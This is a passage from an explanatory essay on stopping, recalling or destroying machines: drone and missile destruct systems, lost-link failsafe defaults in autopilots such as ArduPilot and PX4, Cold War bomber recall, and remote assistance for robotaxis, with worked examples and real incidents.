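In 2011 the US Navy took the MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, to sea on the frigate Halyburton. That June, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office of operational testing, sent Congress a critical report on the aircraft. A passage that the blogger CDR Salamander reproduced in *Fire Scout Early Fielding Report* describes how an operator's headset cord touched the space bar on his keyboard and started the helicopter's self-destruct countdown.

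Touching the space bar activated the selection in the current window, as the "Enter" key would. The crew discovered this only when the countdown began. Fox News reported that completing a self-destruct took several steps, and the crew saved the helicopter.

The same software had a similar fault. If an operator deleted a target from the target list during a flight, the control station lost its link to the aircraft, and the crew had to use an emergency procedure to regain control. In both cases, a routine action had a drastic effect that the operator did not intend and could not have predicted.

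DOT&E's main concern was the fragile data link, which had contributed to the failure of half of the 58 missions from the Halyburton, according to UAS Vision. The year before, a Fire Scout had strayed into airspace near Washington after controllers lost contact with it. Navy officials disputed much of the report. Breaking Defense (2011) quoted an admiral who denied that a five-minute loss of the link made a five-hour mission incomplete, and officials said that the crew had fixed the problems early in the voyage. The objections it reported concerned how the testers had counted missions and did not address the space bar.

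No single slip should be able to start a destruct sequence. A common safeguard is to separate arming from firing, so that the operator must take two deliberate actions. If an accidental press happens on one flight in 1,000, two would happen on the same flight about once in a million flights, but only if the accidents are independent. A cord lying across a keyboard can press the space bar twice, so a confirmation box that accepts the same key adds almost no protection. A covered switch away from the keyboard would be much better.

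The countdown also helped by giving the crew time to notice and cancel. A delay like this suits a slow aircraft better than a rocket. A helicopter flying at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres in ten seconds, whereas the impact point of the rocket in the earlier example would move 55 kilometres. Even a two-second confirmation step would use up 11 kilometres of the officer's margin. A range can avoid this delay by arming the system before launch, when there is plenty of time, and leaving a single guarded action for the flight.

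Safeguards against destroying a system by mistake may make it harder to destroy one in time, and vice versa. Extra confirmation steps make accidental destruction less likely but slow down necessary destruction. Faster automatic triggers protect people on the ground but leave less time to discover that the data are wrong. Better data and well-separated controls are worth having partly because they reduce one risk without increasing the other much.

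### Nuclear missiles

Test missiles carry destruct systems like those on space rockets. During the third test of the Trident II, a submarine-launched missile, a safety officer came within seconds of destroying it. Nuclear-armed missiles in service had no such system when the physicist Frankel (1990) proposed one in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. It would let a country destroy its own missile after an accidental or unauthorised launch.

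In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of their own weapons involved in an accident. This promise arguably covered missiles in flight. Frankel searched archives and questioned former officials, and found no sign that the US government had studied how to disable or destroy a missile after launch.

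Unlike a stray rocket, a missile launched by a rogue crew may be flying perfectly towards its programmed target. Its sensors can establish where it is but not whether the president ordered the launch. An automatic trigger like the AFSS would therefore not help, so people have to decide whether to destroy the missile.

Frankel proposed that satellites and sensors at the launch sites report every launch to a control centre, where the authorities would decide whether to abort. Only a country's leaders can define which launches are unauthorised, so he proposed that they also hold the authority to destroy. If they delegated the power to launch during a crisis, they would have to delegate the power to destroy to the same level. At any level without authority to decide on a launch, different people would handle launching and destroying, presumably so that a rogue crew could not control both.

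The destruct signal would be a random 32-digit binary number that matched one stored in the missile. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so if the receiver accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing the right one would be about one in 43 million. Frankel allowed for 50 different codes, each sent six times, for a total of 9,600 digits. At 160 digits per second, with long pauses between messages, the transmission would take ten minutes. A rate that low lets the receiver filter out most of the noise, and Frankel calculated that a satellite 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre would need only 12 watts of transmitter power.

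Timing was harder, because a missile's engines might burn out before anybody had detected the launch, judged whether it was legitimate and sent the order to destroy it. Frankel therefore expected most destruction to happen later, while the warheads were coasting through space. By then the other side's radars would have detected them.

Frankel wanted the other side to be able to observe the warhead's destruction. Silently disarming it would be cheapest, but the country in its path would have no reason to believe it was harmless and might fire back. Ordinary explosives might be enough, though a country could fake the destruction with a blast that left the warhead intact. A very small nuclear explosion in space would be more convincing, because satellites could detect its X-rays. For cruise missiles, which fly through the air under their own guidance, he suggested less drastic options, such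 as disarming the warhead and sending the missile to an empty part of the ocean.

Military commanders had long opposed fitting nuclear missiles with a way to disable them after launch. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Power's warning that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let agents with the right knowledge "dud" the weapon. It also quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who says that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US land-based missiles, would not put destruct systems on missiles in service because it feared the Soviets might learn how to blow them all up after launch. An enemy that merely believed it had the codes might also be more willing to attack.

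Guessing a destruct code is nearly impossible, but a spy could steal one. Frankel proposed changing the codes regularly, storing them at separate sites and splitting some of them so that no single site held a whole code. A thief would then get the codes for only a fraction of the missiles. He also proposed a second signal, a "disable code", which would permanently switch off the destruct receiver once leaders had irrevocably decided on a deliberate nuclear attack. They could send it even before the launch order.

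This is a good answer to the fear of losing the whole force at once, but it adds another signal that has to get through and another secret to protect. Anyone who obtained both the means to launch and the disable code could send a missile that nobody could stop. Frankel suggested keeping the disable codes near the top of the chain of command even if leaders had delegated the launch codes. He gave no similar reassurance about reliability. Retired submarine commanders told him they were extremely uncomfortable with destruct systems, mainly because the systems would make the weapons more complex and less dependable.

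They disliked permissive action links even more. These are electronic locks that prevent a crew from using a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. The US Navy's weapons did not have them in 1990, and Frankel conceded that adding them would be much cheaper than building a destruct system. For a rogue crew, a lock is probably the better investment, since it works before launch and leaves no missile for foreign radar to detect. But a lock does not stop a launch that leaders order because of a false warning. Only a destruct system could let them act on information that arrives in the 20 minutes or so after launch.

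The hardest objection to answer is that leaders who can call off an attack may be readier to order one. Let k be the factor by which mistaken launches would increase, and r the share of them that the destruct system would make harmless. The expected harm is then k(1 − r) times what it was before. If r is 90%, the system reduces expected harm unless mistaken launches become at least ten times as common. If r is 50%, a doubling cancels the benefit. The value of r depends both on the equipment and on whether the other country, having seen the missiles coming, holds its fire and believes that they have been destroyed.

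Frankel replied that 40 years of nuclear history gave little reason to think leaders would "play chicken" in this way. But leaders could not call off a missile during those years, so their caution is weak evidence of how they would behave if they could. Frankel also argued that the extra time would make a threat to launch on warning more credible, which would be true only if leaders were more willing to launch.

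The idea still had support after the Cold War. Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, reported that former US senator Sam Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to install self-destruct devices, which he considered cheaper and more effective against accidental launches than missile defence. Nunn was still proposing this 11 years after Frankel's article, which suggests that neither the United States nor Russia had adopted it.

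### When destruction is better than stopping or recall

Let E be the expected harm if a machine carries on, and r the chance that an order to stop or return will work. Let M be the value of the machine and its load, and W the expected harm from the wreckage. If the destruct function is reliable, destroying the machine results in an expected loss of M + W. Ordering it to stop or return leaves an expected harm of (1 − r)E. Destruction is therefore better when M + W is less than (1 − r)E. The figures in the table are invented.

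| Situation | E | r | M + W | (1 − r)E | Better command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone drifting towards a busy road, obeying commands | 100 | 95% | 50 | 5 | Recall |
| Same drone, ignoring most commands | 100 | 20% | 50 | 80 | Destroy |
| Same faulty drone, directly above a crowd | 100 | 20% | 240 | 80 | Recall |
| Rocket heading for a town | 10,000 | 0% | 1,000 | 10,000 | Destroy |

Whether to destroy a system depends on more than the danger it poses. In the first three rows, E is the same, but the answer changes with the chance that the drone will obey and with what lies underneath it. A destruct function also has to work when the rest of the machine does not. If it shares a receiver or a battery with the recall function, the fault that makes recall unlikely to work may also disable the destruct function.

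An operator with enough time can order a recall first and destroy the machine only if it fails to respond. For the faulty drone near the road, this lowers the expected loss from 50 to 0.8 × 50 = 40. But if the drone is 20 seconds from the road and the operator needs 30 seconds to see whether it is turning back, the operator has to choose one command.

Time also affects who should decide. An automatic trigger is better when the machine's own sensors can measure the danger and a few seconds matter, as with a rocket. A person has to decide when the danger depends on something no sensor can measure, such as whether anybody authorised a launch.

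Designers can also combine the two triggers. Suppose each trigger, used alone, would destroy the machine on 1% of normal flights and fail to destroy it in 1% of real emergencies, and that their errors are independent. If either trigger is enough to destroy the machine, about 2% of normal flights end needlessly, but only one emergency in 10,000 is missed. If both are required, only one normal flight in 10,000 ends needlessly, but about 2% of emergencies are missed. Letting either trigger destroy the machine suits a cheap machine that could kill many people, while requiring both suits an expensive one that could do little damage.

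## What should a system do when it loses contact?

An operator cannot stop, recall or destroy a machine that the command never reaches. Engineers call the loss of the radio or network connection between operator and system a lost link. Suppose the customer phones about the children in the garden just after the delivery drone has flown behind a hill that blocks its radio. The operator can't send that information to the drone, which can still act, but only on the information it already had. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what the drone will do if the link fails, and store that decision on board as its default.

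Whoever sets the default response to a lost link usually does so before take-off, without knowing what will happen on the flight. The robot in the off-switch game could wait for an answer, but a machine that has lost its link may never receive one.

The drone also has to detect that the link has failed. An operator who sends nothing over a working link has presumably seen no reason to object, but her silence is not evidence of that once the link has failed. Ground stations therefore send short "heartbeat" messages at regular intervals, and the autopilot treats a long enough gap as a lost link. According to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, a manual page for a widely used open-source autopilot, some cheap radio receivers defeat this kind of check by repeating the pilot's last stick positions after the signal is lost, so the autopilot cannot detect that the pilot has lost control.

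A heartbeat shows only that the computer on the ground is running, and the operator may have left the room. The "dead man's throttle" on a train checks the person instead. TIME's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described how the train makes an emergency stop if the driver releases a pedal or lever.

### Five defaults

Each of the common defaults is right if certain things are true of the world, and the machine often cannot check them.

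| Default | What it assumes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The plan is still right and needs no help from the operator | The drone delivers into a garden full of children |
| Hold | The link will come back soon, and this is a safe place to wait | The battery runs out above a road |
| Return home | The machine knows where it is, and both home and the way there are clear | The drone flies into a crane or lands on a spot that is no longer empty |
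| Land | The ground below is safe, and someone can collect the machine | The drone comes down in a lake |
| Terminate | Carrying on would do more harm than the wreckage | A drone with a brief radio fault falls on a parked car |

PX4, another open-source autopilot, ranks its responses from least to most severe: warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. If two faults trigger different responses, the autopilot takes the more severe one, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. The order is fixed, even though the danger of each response depends on where the drone is. Landing ranks above returning, but a drone over water should fly home if it still can.

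The best default can also change during a flight. ArduPilot lets users tell a copter to continue if it loses the link during an automatic mission, which makes sense for a survey of an empty field. A separate setting tells it to continue any landing it has already begun, since a drone two metres above its charging pad gains nothing by climbing away to fly home. ArduPilot's *Failsafes* lists holding and returning as options for ground vehicles. A rover can hold for hours using little energy, but holding is dangerous if it has stopped on a level crossing.

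### How auto-home works

Returning home is a common default for drones. The table gives the usual sequence for a copter, drawn from *RTL Mode* ("return to launch") in the ArduPilot manual and *Return Mode (Multicopter)* in the PX4 manual.

| Step | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | To at least 15 metres, unless the user changes it | To at least 60 metres, unless the user changes it |
| Destination | The nearest rally point (a landing place the user has marked), or home if there is none | The nearest of home and any rally points |
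| Route | A straight line, unless the user turns on path planning | The shortest path that respects the geofence, the drone's permitted area |
| Arrival | Hovers for a set time, then lands or holds at a low height | Lands straight away |

An operator can start the sequence with a switch. The automatic triggers include a lost link, a low battery and a breach of the geofence. PX4 can also turn the drone back when the flying time left in the battery falls to the time needed to get home. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity, this function never triggers, and PX4 gives no warning that the function is inactive.

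The copter climbs before flying home so that it clears obstacles, but the two autopilots have different default heights. Suppose a copter is flying at 10 metres when it loses its link, with a row of 30-metre trees between it and home. On ArduPilot's default setting, it climbs to 15 metres and flies into the trees. On PX4's, it climbs to 60 metres and passes over them, though it uses more battery and moves closer to other air traffic. An operator should set the height to clear the tallest object in the area, because a copter without obstacle sensors cannot detect what is in its path.

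ArduPilot's copter measures altitude mainly by air pressure, so a change in the weather can make it fly at the wrong height. Near the ground, a pressure drop of one hectopascal makes it fly about 8 metres lower than intended, which is more than half of the default return altitude of 15 metres.

An aeroplane can't hover, so it circles over home instead. According to ArduPilot's *RTL Mode (Return To Launch)*, it keeps circling until it receives other instructions or runs out of fuel, unless the user has set up an automatic landing. If the link never comes back, an aeroplane without automatic landing eventually crashes, but in a place the operator chose.

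The operator has to act deliberately to regain control. After the radio signal returns, ArduPilot's copter keeps flying home until the pilot moves the mode switch to another position and then to the mode she wants. This is sensible because a copter that resumed its mission whenever a flickering signal returned might reverse direction repeatedly. PX4 normally lets the pilot take back control by moving the sticks sharply, but it disables this shortcut during the pause before a failsafe action, when she has to use the mode switch.

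All of this requires a position estimate. If satellite navigation is unusable, ArduPilot's copter lands where it is. PX4 tries to return, then to land, and descends if it has no position estimate at all. Aeroplanes running PX4 first circle at a constant bank angle for a while, in case the position estimate comes back.

### How long to wait before acting

Radio links often drop out for a moment, so an autopilot waits for a set time, the timeout, before it treats the link as lost. An aircraft flying at 25 metres per second with a 30-second timeout covers 750 metres before it responds to a lost link, and the operator cannot intervene during that time. A shorter timeout reduces this distance but sends the aircraft home for dropouts that would have ended on their own.

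To see the size of the trade-off, suppose that each flight has one harmless dropout, which lasts 5 seconds on average, and that the chance it lasts longer than t seconds is exp(−t/5). These figures are invented, but the pattern of many short dropouts and few long ones is realistic.

| Timeout | Distance flown before the aircraft responds | Needless returns per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 125 m | 368 |
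| 10 seconds | 250 m | 135 |
| 20 seconds | 500 m | 18 |
| 30 seconds | 750 m | 2 |
| 60 seconds | 1,500 m | fewer than 1 |

Lengthening the timeout from 5 to 20 seconds prevents 350 needless returns and adds 375 metres. Lengthening it from 30 to 60 seconds prevents about two and adds 750 metres, so on these figures the longest timeout is hard to justify. It would be easier to justify on a link with longer dropouts. The drone maker DeltaQuad sets 60 seconds as its default, according to its *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*.

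A long timeout also uses up battery. If the aircraft is flying away from home, each second of waiting adds a second to the trip out and another to the trip back, so a 60-second timeout uses two minutes of the reserve.

Both autopilots avoid part of the trade-off by responding in two stages. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a short timeout, after which the aeroplane normally circles, and a longer one, after which it flies home. Circling keeps the aircraft near where the link failed, and the change of direction may help its antenna pick up the signal again. If the signal returns during the first stage, the aeroplane resumes what it was doing.

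With the figures above, an aircraft that starts to circle 5 seconds after losing contact and goes home after 30 would travel only 125 metres further along its route, five-sixths less than if it kept going for the full 30 seconds. It would circle needlessly on 368 flights in 1,000, but on all except about two of those it would resume its mission, typically after a few seconds. The reduction in distance flown without contact easily justifies these short delays. This approach suits an aircraft over fields better than one over a football stadium, where circling keeps it above the people an operator would want it to move away from.

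PX4 likewise has separate settings for how long it waits before declaring the link lost and how long it then holds before acting. The first must be short when a person is flying by hand, because the drone keeps following the last stick position until the timeout ends. If the link dropped during a turn or a dive, a 30-second timeout would let that manoeuvre continue for too long. The second can be longer, and PX4's documentation suggests lengthening it for long-range flights with patchy reception.

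### When auto-home fails

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost contact with its operators about 75 minutes after it took off from Patuxent River, Maryland. Its program should have brought it back to base, but it flew 32 kilometres in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington (FlightGlobal, 2010). The Navy blamed a software anomaly that let the aircraft depart from its preprogrammed procedures. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put the time without contact at about 20 minutes and the distance from the capital at about 40 miles.

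The operators recovered the helicopter by switching to a second ground control station. A spare station is a valuable supplement to a default because it restores the operator's ability to override the system. The fault was in the aircraft's own software, so a better default might not have helped.

A geofence is another check on a machine that goes the wrong way. PX4's standard fence triggers only after the drone has crossed it, so PX4's developers have added an inner boundary with a milder response. The drone might hold at the inner line and terminate its flight only if it still crosses the outer one. The gap between the lines has to be at least the stopping distance, which is v²/(2a) for a copter flying at speed v and braking at rate a. At 12 metres per second and 3 metres per second squared, this is 24 metres. The gap should be wider if there is wind or the drone's position is uncertain.

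On 13 September 2009, US Air Force operators lost control of a larger aircraft, an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. The Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* reports that a crewed aircraft took "proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents, adds that the drone was heading for Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control had failed, an F-15E fighter destroyed its engine with a missile. The controller regained control at the last minute and steered the Reaper into a mountainside.

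By then, the controller could no longer recall the Reaper and could choose only where it crashed. The fighter served as a destruct system that shared no parts with the Reaper. This worked only because the Air Force had a fighter within reach and the Reaper was far enough from the border for the fighter to arrive in time.

Two smaller Predator drones had disappeared earlier that year. The one lost on 20 April was carrying a Hellfire missile and did not return to its base after contact failed. Searchers found the wreckage the next day, downwind of its last reported position. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) attributed the loss to a catastrophic electrical failure, most likely a short circuit. The other, lost on 13 May, was never found. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) ruled out the weather, the crew,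 fuel starvation and maintenance, but found no cause.

In the April case, the fault that cut the link probably also left the aircraft unable to fly home. Similarly, in a Predator crash in June 2015, a fuel leak caught fire and damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls. The U.S. Air Force investigation found that this damage prevented the aircraft from flying its lost-link route.

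Suppose 98% of lost links come from harmless radio trouble, after which auto-home works 99% of the time, and 2% come from damage to the aircraft, after which it works 10% of the time. Auto-home then fails in 2.8% of cases, and about 65% of those failures involve damaged aircraft. A company that tests auto-home only by switching off the transmitter on a healthy drone would measure a 1% failure rate and miss the failures caused by damage. It should also test with a failing power supply and, if possible, give the return function its own battery.

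In both 2009 Predator losses, investigators reported that the link from the aircraft to the ground was lost. An autopilot can fail to detect this even on a healthy aircraft, because the operator's commands may still be arriving while the operator sees nothing. To catch such failures, ArduPilot has an optional setting that starts the failsafe if the telemetry radio reports that the ground station is no longer receiving.

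These accidents show how auto-home can fail, but not how often. Accident boards do not investigate the drones that lose contact and come home.

### Wrong homes and false positions

Auto-home can also work as designed and still take the machine to the wrong place. In ArduPilot, home is where the operator armed the copter (enabled its motors) before take-off. If she arms it on a boat that then travels at 5 metres per second, the boat will be 6 kilometres away after 20 minutes, and the copter will return to open water. She can update the home point during the flight, but only until the link fails. A fixed rally point on shore would be safer.

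A home point can also be wrong from the start. If the copter takes off before its receiver has a satellite fix, ArduPilot sets home to wherever the copter is when the first fix arrives, which could be above a motorway. The standard pre-takeoff checks are meant to prevent this, but users can turn them off.

False satellite positions are harder to detect. In spoofing, a transmitter imitates navigation satellites and can make a receiver report the wrong position. If the reported position is 2 kilometres east of the true one, the drone will fly until the reported position matches home, then land 2 kilometres west of home. Every reading will look normal on the way, and a geofence that relies on the same receiver will not detect the error.

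PX4 can compare the positions from two satellite receivers and respond if they differ by more than 5 metres horizontally for two seconds. This would catch one faulty receiver, but two receivers picking up the same false signal will tend to report the same false position. Detecting that would require a second source that works differently, such as matching camera images to a map. Users can choose return as the response to a mismatch, but this is an odd choice because returning depends on the position that is in doubt. Landing makes more sense if the ground below is likely to be clear.

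### Making recall the result of silence

During the Cold War, the US Air Force wanted to get its nuclear bombers into the air within minutes of a warning, before Soviet missiles could destroy them on the ground, but the warning might be false. One option was to send the bombers towards their targets and radio them to turn back if the warning proved false, but any crew that missed the message would start a nuclear war.

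The Air Force did the reverse. Under a scheme called "Fail Safe", later known as "positive control", crews flew to a set point on their route and turned for home unless they received a coded order to go on. According to TIME, they could not arm their weapons before that point. The Air Force explained the scheme to the heads of the armed services in a top-secret 1958 paper, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, since published by the Office of the Historian. In tests over the preceding months, the order to go on had reached 95% of the aircraft.

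Suppose 100 bombers take off and any message fails to reach five of them. If the default is to attack and the alarm is false, five crews miss the recall and bomb the Soviet Union. If the default is to return and the attack is real, five crews miss the order and go home, while the other 95 carry on. Under the second default, a bomber that receives no order turns back, whether its radio is broken, its headquarters has been destroyed or its commanders have decided not to attack.

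Let s be the chance that the operator would want the machine to turn back, A the harm if it carries on against her wishes, and M the loss if it turns back needlessly. If messages fail with probability q in either direction, carrying on by default has an expected loss of qsA, and turning back by default has an expected loss of q(1 − s)M. Turning back is therefore the better default when sA is greater than (1 − s)M. The q cancels out, so a more reliable radio makes the default matter less often but does not change which default is better.

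For the bombers, A was a nuclear war and M was a slightly weaker retaliation, so turning back was better even if the alarm was almost certainly real. Suppose a delivery drone loses 1 point for a needless return and 200 for an unwanted delivery. It should turn back if the chance that the operator would object to the delivery is more than about 0.5%. The estimate of that chance should take the failed link into account, since the chance may be higher than usual if damage to the drone could have caused the failure.

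The Air Force overstated the scheme's safety when it told the service chiefs that there was not "the slightest risk" if an alert proved false. Burr (2010) cites a former B-52 pilot, Don Clawson, who wrote that no electronic lock prevented a crew from arming and dropping its weapons. The default was an instruction, so it depended on the crew's integrity. A false "go" message would also have defeated it, so crews had to authenticate their orders and act together.

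The scheme also did not control how the other side would react before the bombers turned round. An observer watching them approach could not tell which default their crews were following. TIME reported that the United States had put alert crews into the air during the Suez crisis of 1956 so that they would show up on Soviet radar.

The 1958 paper is also relevant to the objection that leaders who can call off an attack may be more willing to start one. The Air Force would not have wanted to launch missiles on an uncertain warning, because nobody could turn them back. Bombers could turn back, so its chief of staff had already instructed the bomber force to launch automatically in a "defense emergency". The ability to recall the bombers did make the Air Force more willing to launch them, though a take-off falls far short of an attack.

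### Jamming and the new US rules

A drone that returns home whenever it loses contact is easy to defeat, because anyone who can block its radio can send it home. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam radio links and satellite navigation on a large scale, so a lost link is often the result of deliberate enemy action. If the jamming also blocks satellite navigation, the drone may not get home at all, and a copter that lands when it loses contact may be captured.

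An aircraft can navigate for a while without satellites. Aeroplanes running ArduPilot switch to dead reckoning after 20 seconds without a signal, which means estimating their position from their last known place, speed and direction. The error grows with time. If the wind estimate is off by 2 metres per second, after ten minutes the aeroplane will be 1.2 kilometres from its estimated position. That may be accurate enough to leave the jammed area but not to land on a runway.

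Russian and Ukrainian forces have turned to two other solutions. Some drones trail a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, so the operator can still call off an attack until the fibre breaks or runs out. Others use onboard image recognition to fly the last stretch to a target after the radio fails. These drones continue by default, and an operator who notices at the last moment that the target is an ambulance can't stop them, which is why limits on weapons that are out of contact matter so much.

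US civil aviation regulators are trying to make lost links rarer and the response to them more predictable. The FAA proposed its Part 108 rule in August 2025 in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Iridium Satellite Connectivity for BVLOS Drone Operations*, the rule would require operators to ensure before departure that they have communications coverage and lost-link procedures, and to be able to determine each drone's position and altitude throughout the flight. Operators would therefore make part of the decision while planning the flight, when they can still choose a route without radio gaps.

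Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* objects that the proposal asks for "adequate communications coverage" without defining it, and suggests requiring a link that is available more than 99% of the time. A number would help, but a useful standard would also limit how long any one gap can last. On a 30-minute flight, 1% is 18 seconds. Eighteen one-second dropouts would not trigger any of the timeouts in the table, but a single 18-second dropout would trigger two of them, and an aircraft flying at 25 metres per second would cover 450 metres without contact.

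A drone that turns for home after losing contact may cross the path of aircraft whose pilots expected it to go straight on. An advisory committee on high-altitude drone flights asked the FAA to develop standard lost-link procedures, which would let pilots and controllers predict the turn. Part 108 would require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones, and their pilots could do so more easily if they knew what a drone would do after losing contact. Ryan noted that a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

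The White House began reviewing the final rule on 10 July 2026, and the legal deadline for issuing it was 7 December. Until the rule takes effect, many companies fly beyond visual range under individual waivers.

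## How can an operator redirect a driverless vehicle without driving it?

When the radio link works, an operator can do more than stop or recall a machine. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistance agents, sometimes thousands of miles away, who help when a car's software can't handle a situation alone, such as a confusing construction zone. The car still does the driving. Remote assistance works only if the software detects that it needs help and an agent is available.

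### From request to reply

The car usually starts the exchange. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, Waymo's agents respond to specific requests that a car sends when its driving system needs help. The agent then looks at data from the car. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, gives camera feeds and vehicle speed as examples.

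Under the same rules, a remote assistant can give the car information or advice, change its goals or tasks, or alert it that it needs to stop safely. The assistant might confirm that a lane is closed, for example, or send the car to wait in a side street. Anyone who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time is a remote driver instead.

The car's software then uses or rejects the reply. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report of a US Senate inquiry, Senator Edward J. Markey's office found that all seven companies it questioned claimed their systems would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox, one of the seven, wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

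This safeguard works only when the car has better evidence than the agent. If its sensors detect a pedestrian ahead, it can safely reject an instruction to move off. But a car usually sends a request because its evidence is unclear, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, like the one that sent a robotaxi past a school bus in Austin. The software may also reject good advice. Smith warned in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that in some situations a car might reject everything its agents recommend.

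An agent's reply is advice, not an override, because the car can reject it. California also requires that a remote assistant be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, which is closer to a true override. The agent still has to know that the car needs to stop. Axios reported that Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, so agents weren't watching every car.

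### Why not drive the car from a distance?

Remote driving is a takeover at a distance, and it depends much more on the network.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers and brakes | The car's software | The distant person |
| What the person sends | An answer, advice or a new goal | A continuous stream of driving commands |
| Effect of one second's extra delay | A stationary car waits a second longer | A car at 30 mph travels 13 metres before a correction arrives |
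| If the link fails | The software is still driving | The software has to take over or stop the car |

Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph covers 4 metres in that time. Tesla told the inquiry that its staff can drive a car remotely, but only at up to 10 mph, which reduces the distance to 1.3 metres.

With remote assistance, the agent's thinking time usually matters more than network delay. Suppose a stationary car sends a question and the agent takes 10 seconds to answer. A slower connection that adds 200 milliseconds to the round trip lengthens the wait by 2%. A child walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 metres in the 10 seconds, and only 30 centimetres in the extra 200 milliseconds. The car therefore needs to check the scene again before it moves, whatever the agent has approved.

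### The Senate inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

The most serious gap in the findings is the number of requests for help. Without it, nobody outside the companies can calculate how often agents give wrong answers or judge whether there are enough agents. California's rules require companies to tell the regulator what triggers a request, how quickly agents respond, and the average and maximum delays on the link, but the listed items do not include how often cars need help.

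Waymo was the only company with remote assistants overseas. Half of its agents worked in the Philippines, where Waymo required them to hold a local driving licence but not a US one. California requires a valid driving licence but doesn't specify that it must be American. Markey's office objected that road rules differ between countries and that a US licence is the most basic evidence that someone knows the American ones. This concern is reasonable when an agent has to interpret a school bus's signals, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so that mistake is poor evidence against overseas staff in particular.

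The inquiry's findings on qualifications cover licences but not how companies train their agents. California requires companies to train and assess agents, and to certify them separately for each type of request they handle. Waymo has a US-based team of its most experienced agents to handle collisions, towing and dealings with the police.

The companies reported quite different delays. The last column below gives the distance a car would cover at 30 mph while a picture travelled to the agent and a command travelled back. It assumes equal delays in both directions for every company except Motional.

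| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case | Distance at 30 mph, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 2.7–3.8 m |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | Not stated | 4.0 m |
| Waymo, overseas agents | 250 ms | Not stated | 6.7 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated | 5.4 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not stated | 5.1 m |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms | – |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | None given | – |

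Markey's office treats this spread as a safety risk but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The distances would be alarming if agents were driving, but they matter much less when the car waits for an answer. Tesla's refusal to provide any figures is the most worrying because its staff can drive the cars remotely.

### A collision and a blocked ambulance

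On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl who had run out between two queuing vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car was travelling at 17 mph, braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries.

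Remote assistance suited the second half of this event. The car was stationary, the agent had time to telephone for help, and the software could carry out a simple instruction to move to the kerb. Remote assistance could hardly have prevented the collision. With Waymo's usual US delays, the car would have travelled 2.3 metres while the picture reached Michigan and a stop command came back, even if the agent had reacted instantly.

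In Austin in March 2026, a robotaxi was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. Bystanders could see what was wrong and shouted at the car to move, but it did not respond.

A police officer reached the car about 30 seconds into a bystander's video. Axios reported that he scanned a QR code on the car's side to contact Waymo, gained access after about 30 seconds, and took nearly another minute to disengage the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance crew found another route, and police said there were no serious consequences.

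The officer needed no information that was hard to get, since anyone in the street could see the ambulance. The delay came from reaching the company and getting control of the car. He then drove it himself instead of explaining to a distant agent where it should go. Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Axios that people are good at muddling through new and uncertain situations, where machine learning does worst. An agent who sees only what the cameras show may find this harder than someone standing in the road.

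### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in front of junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve round them. Waymo suspended its service.

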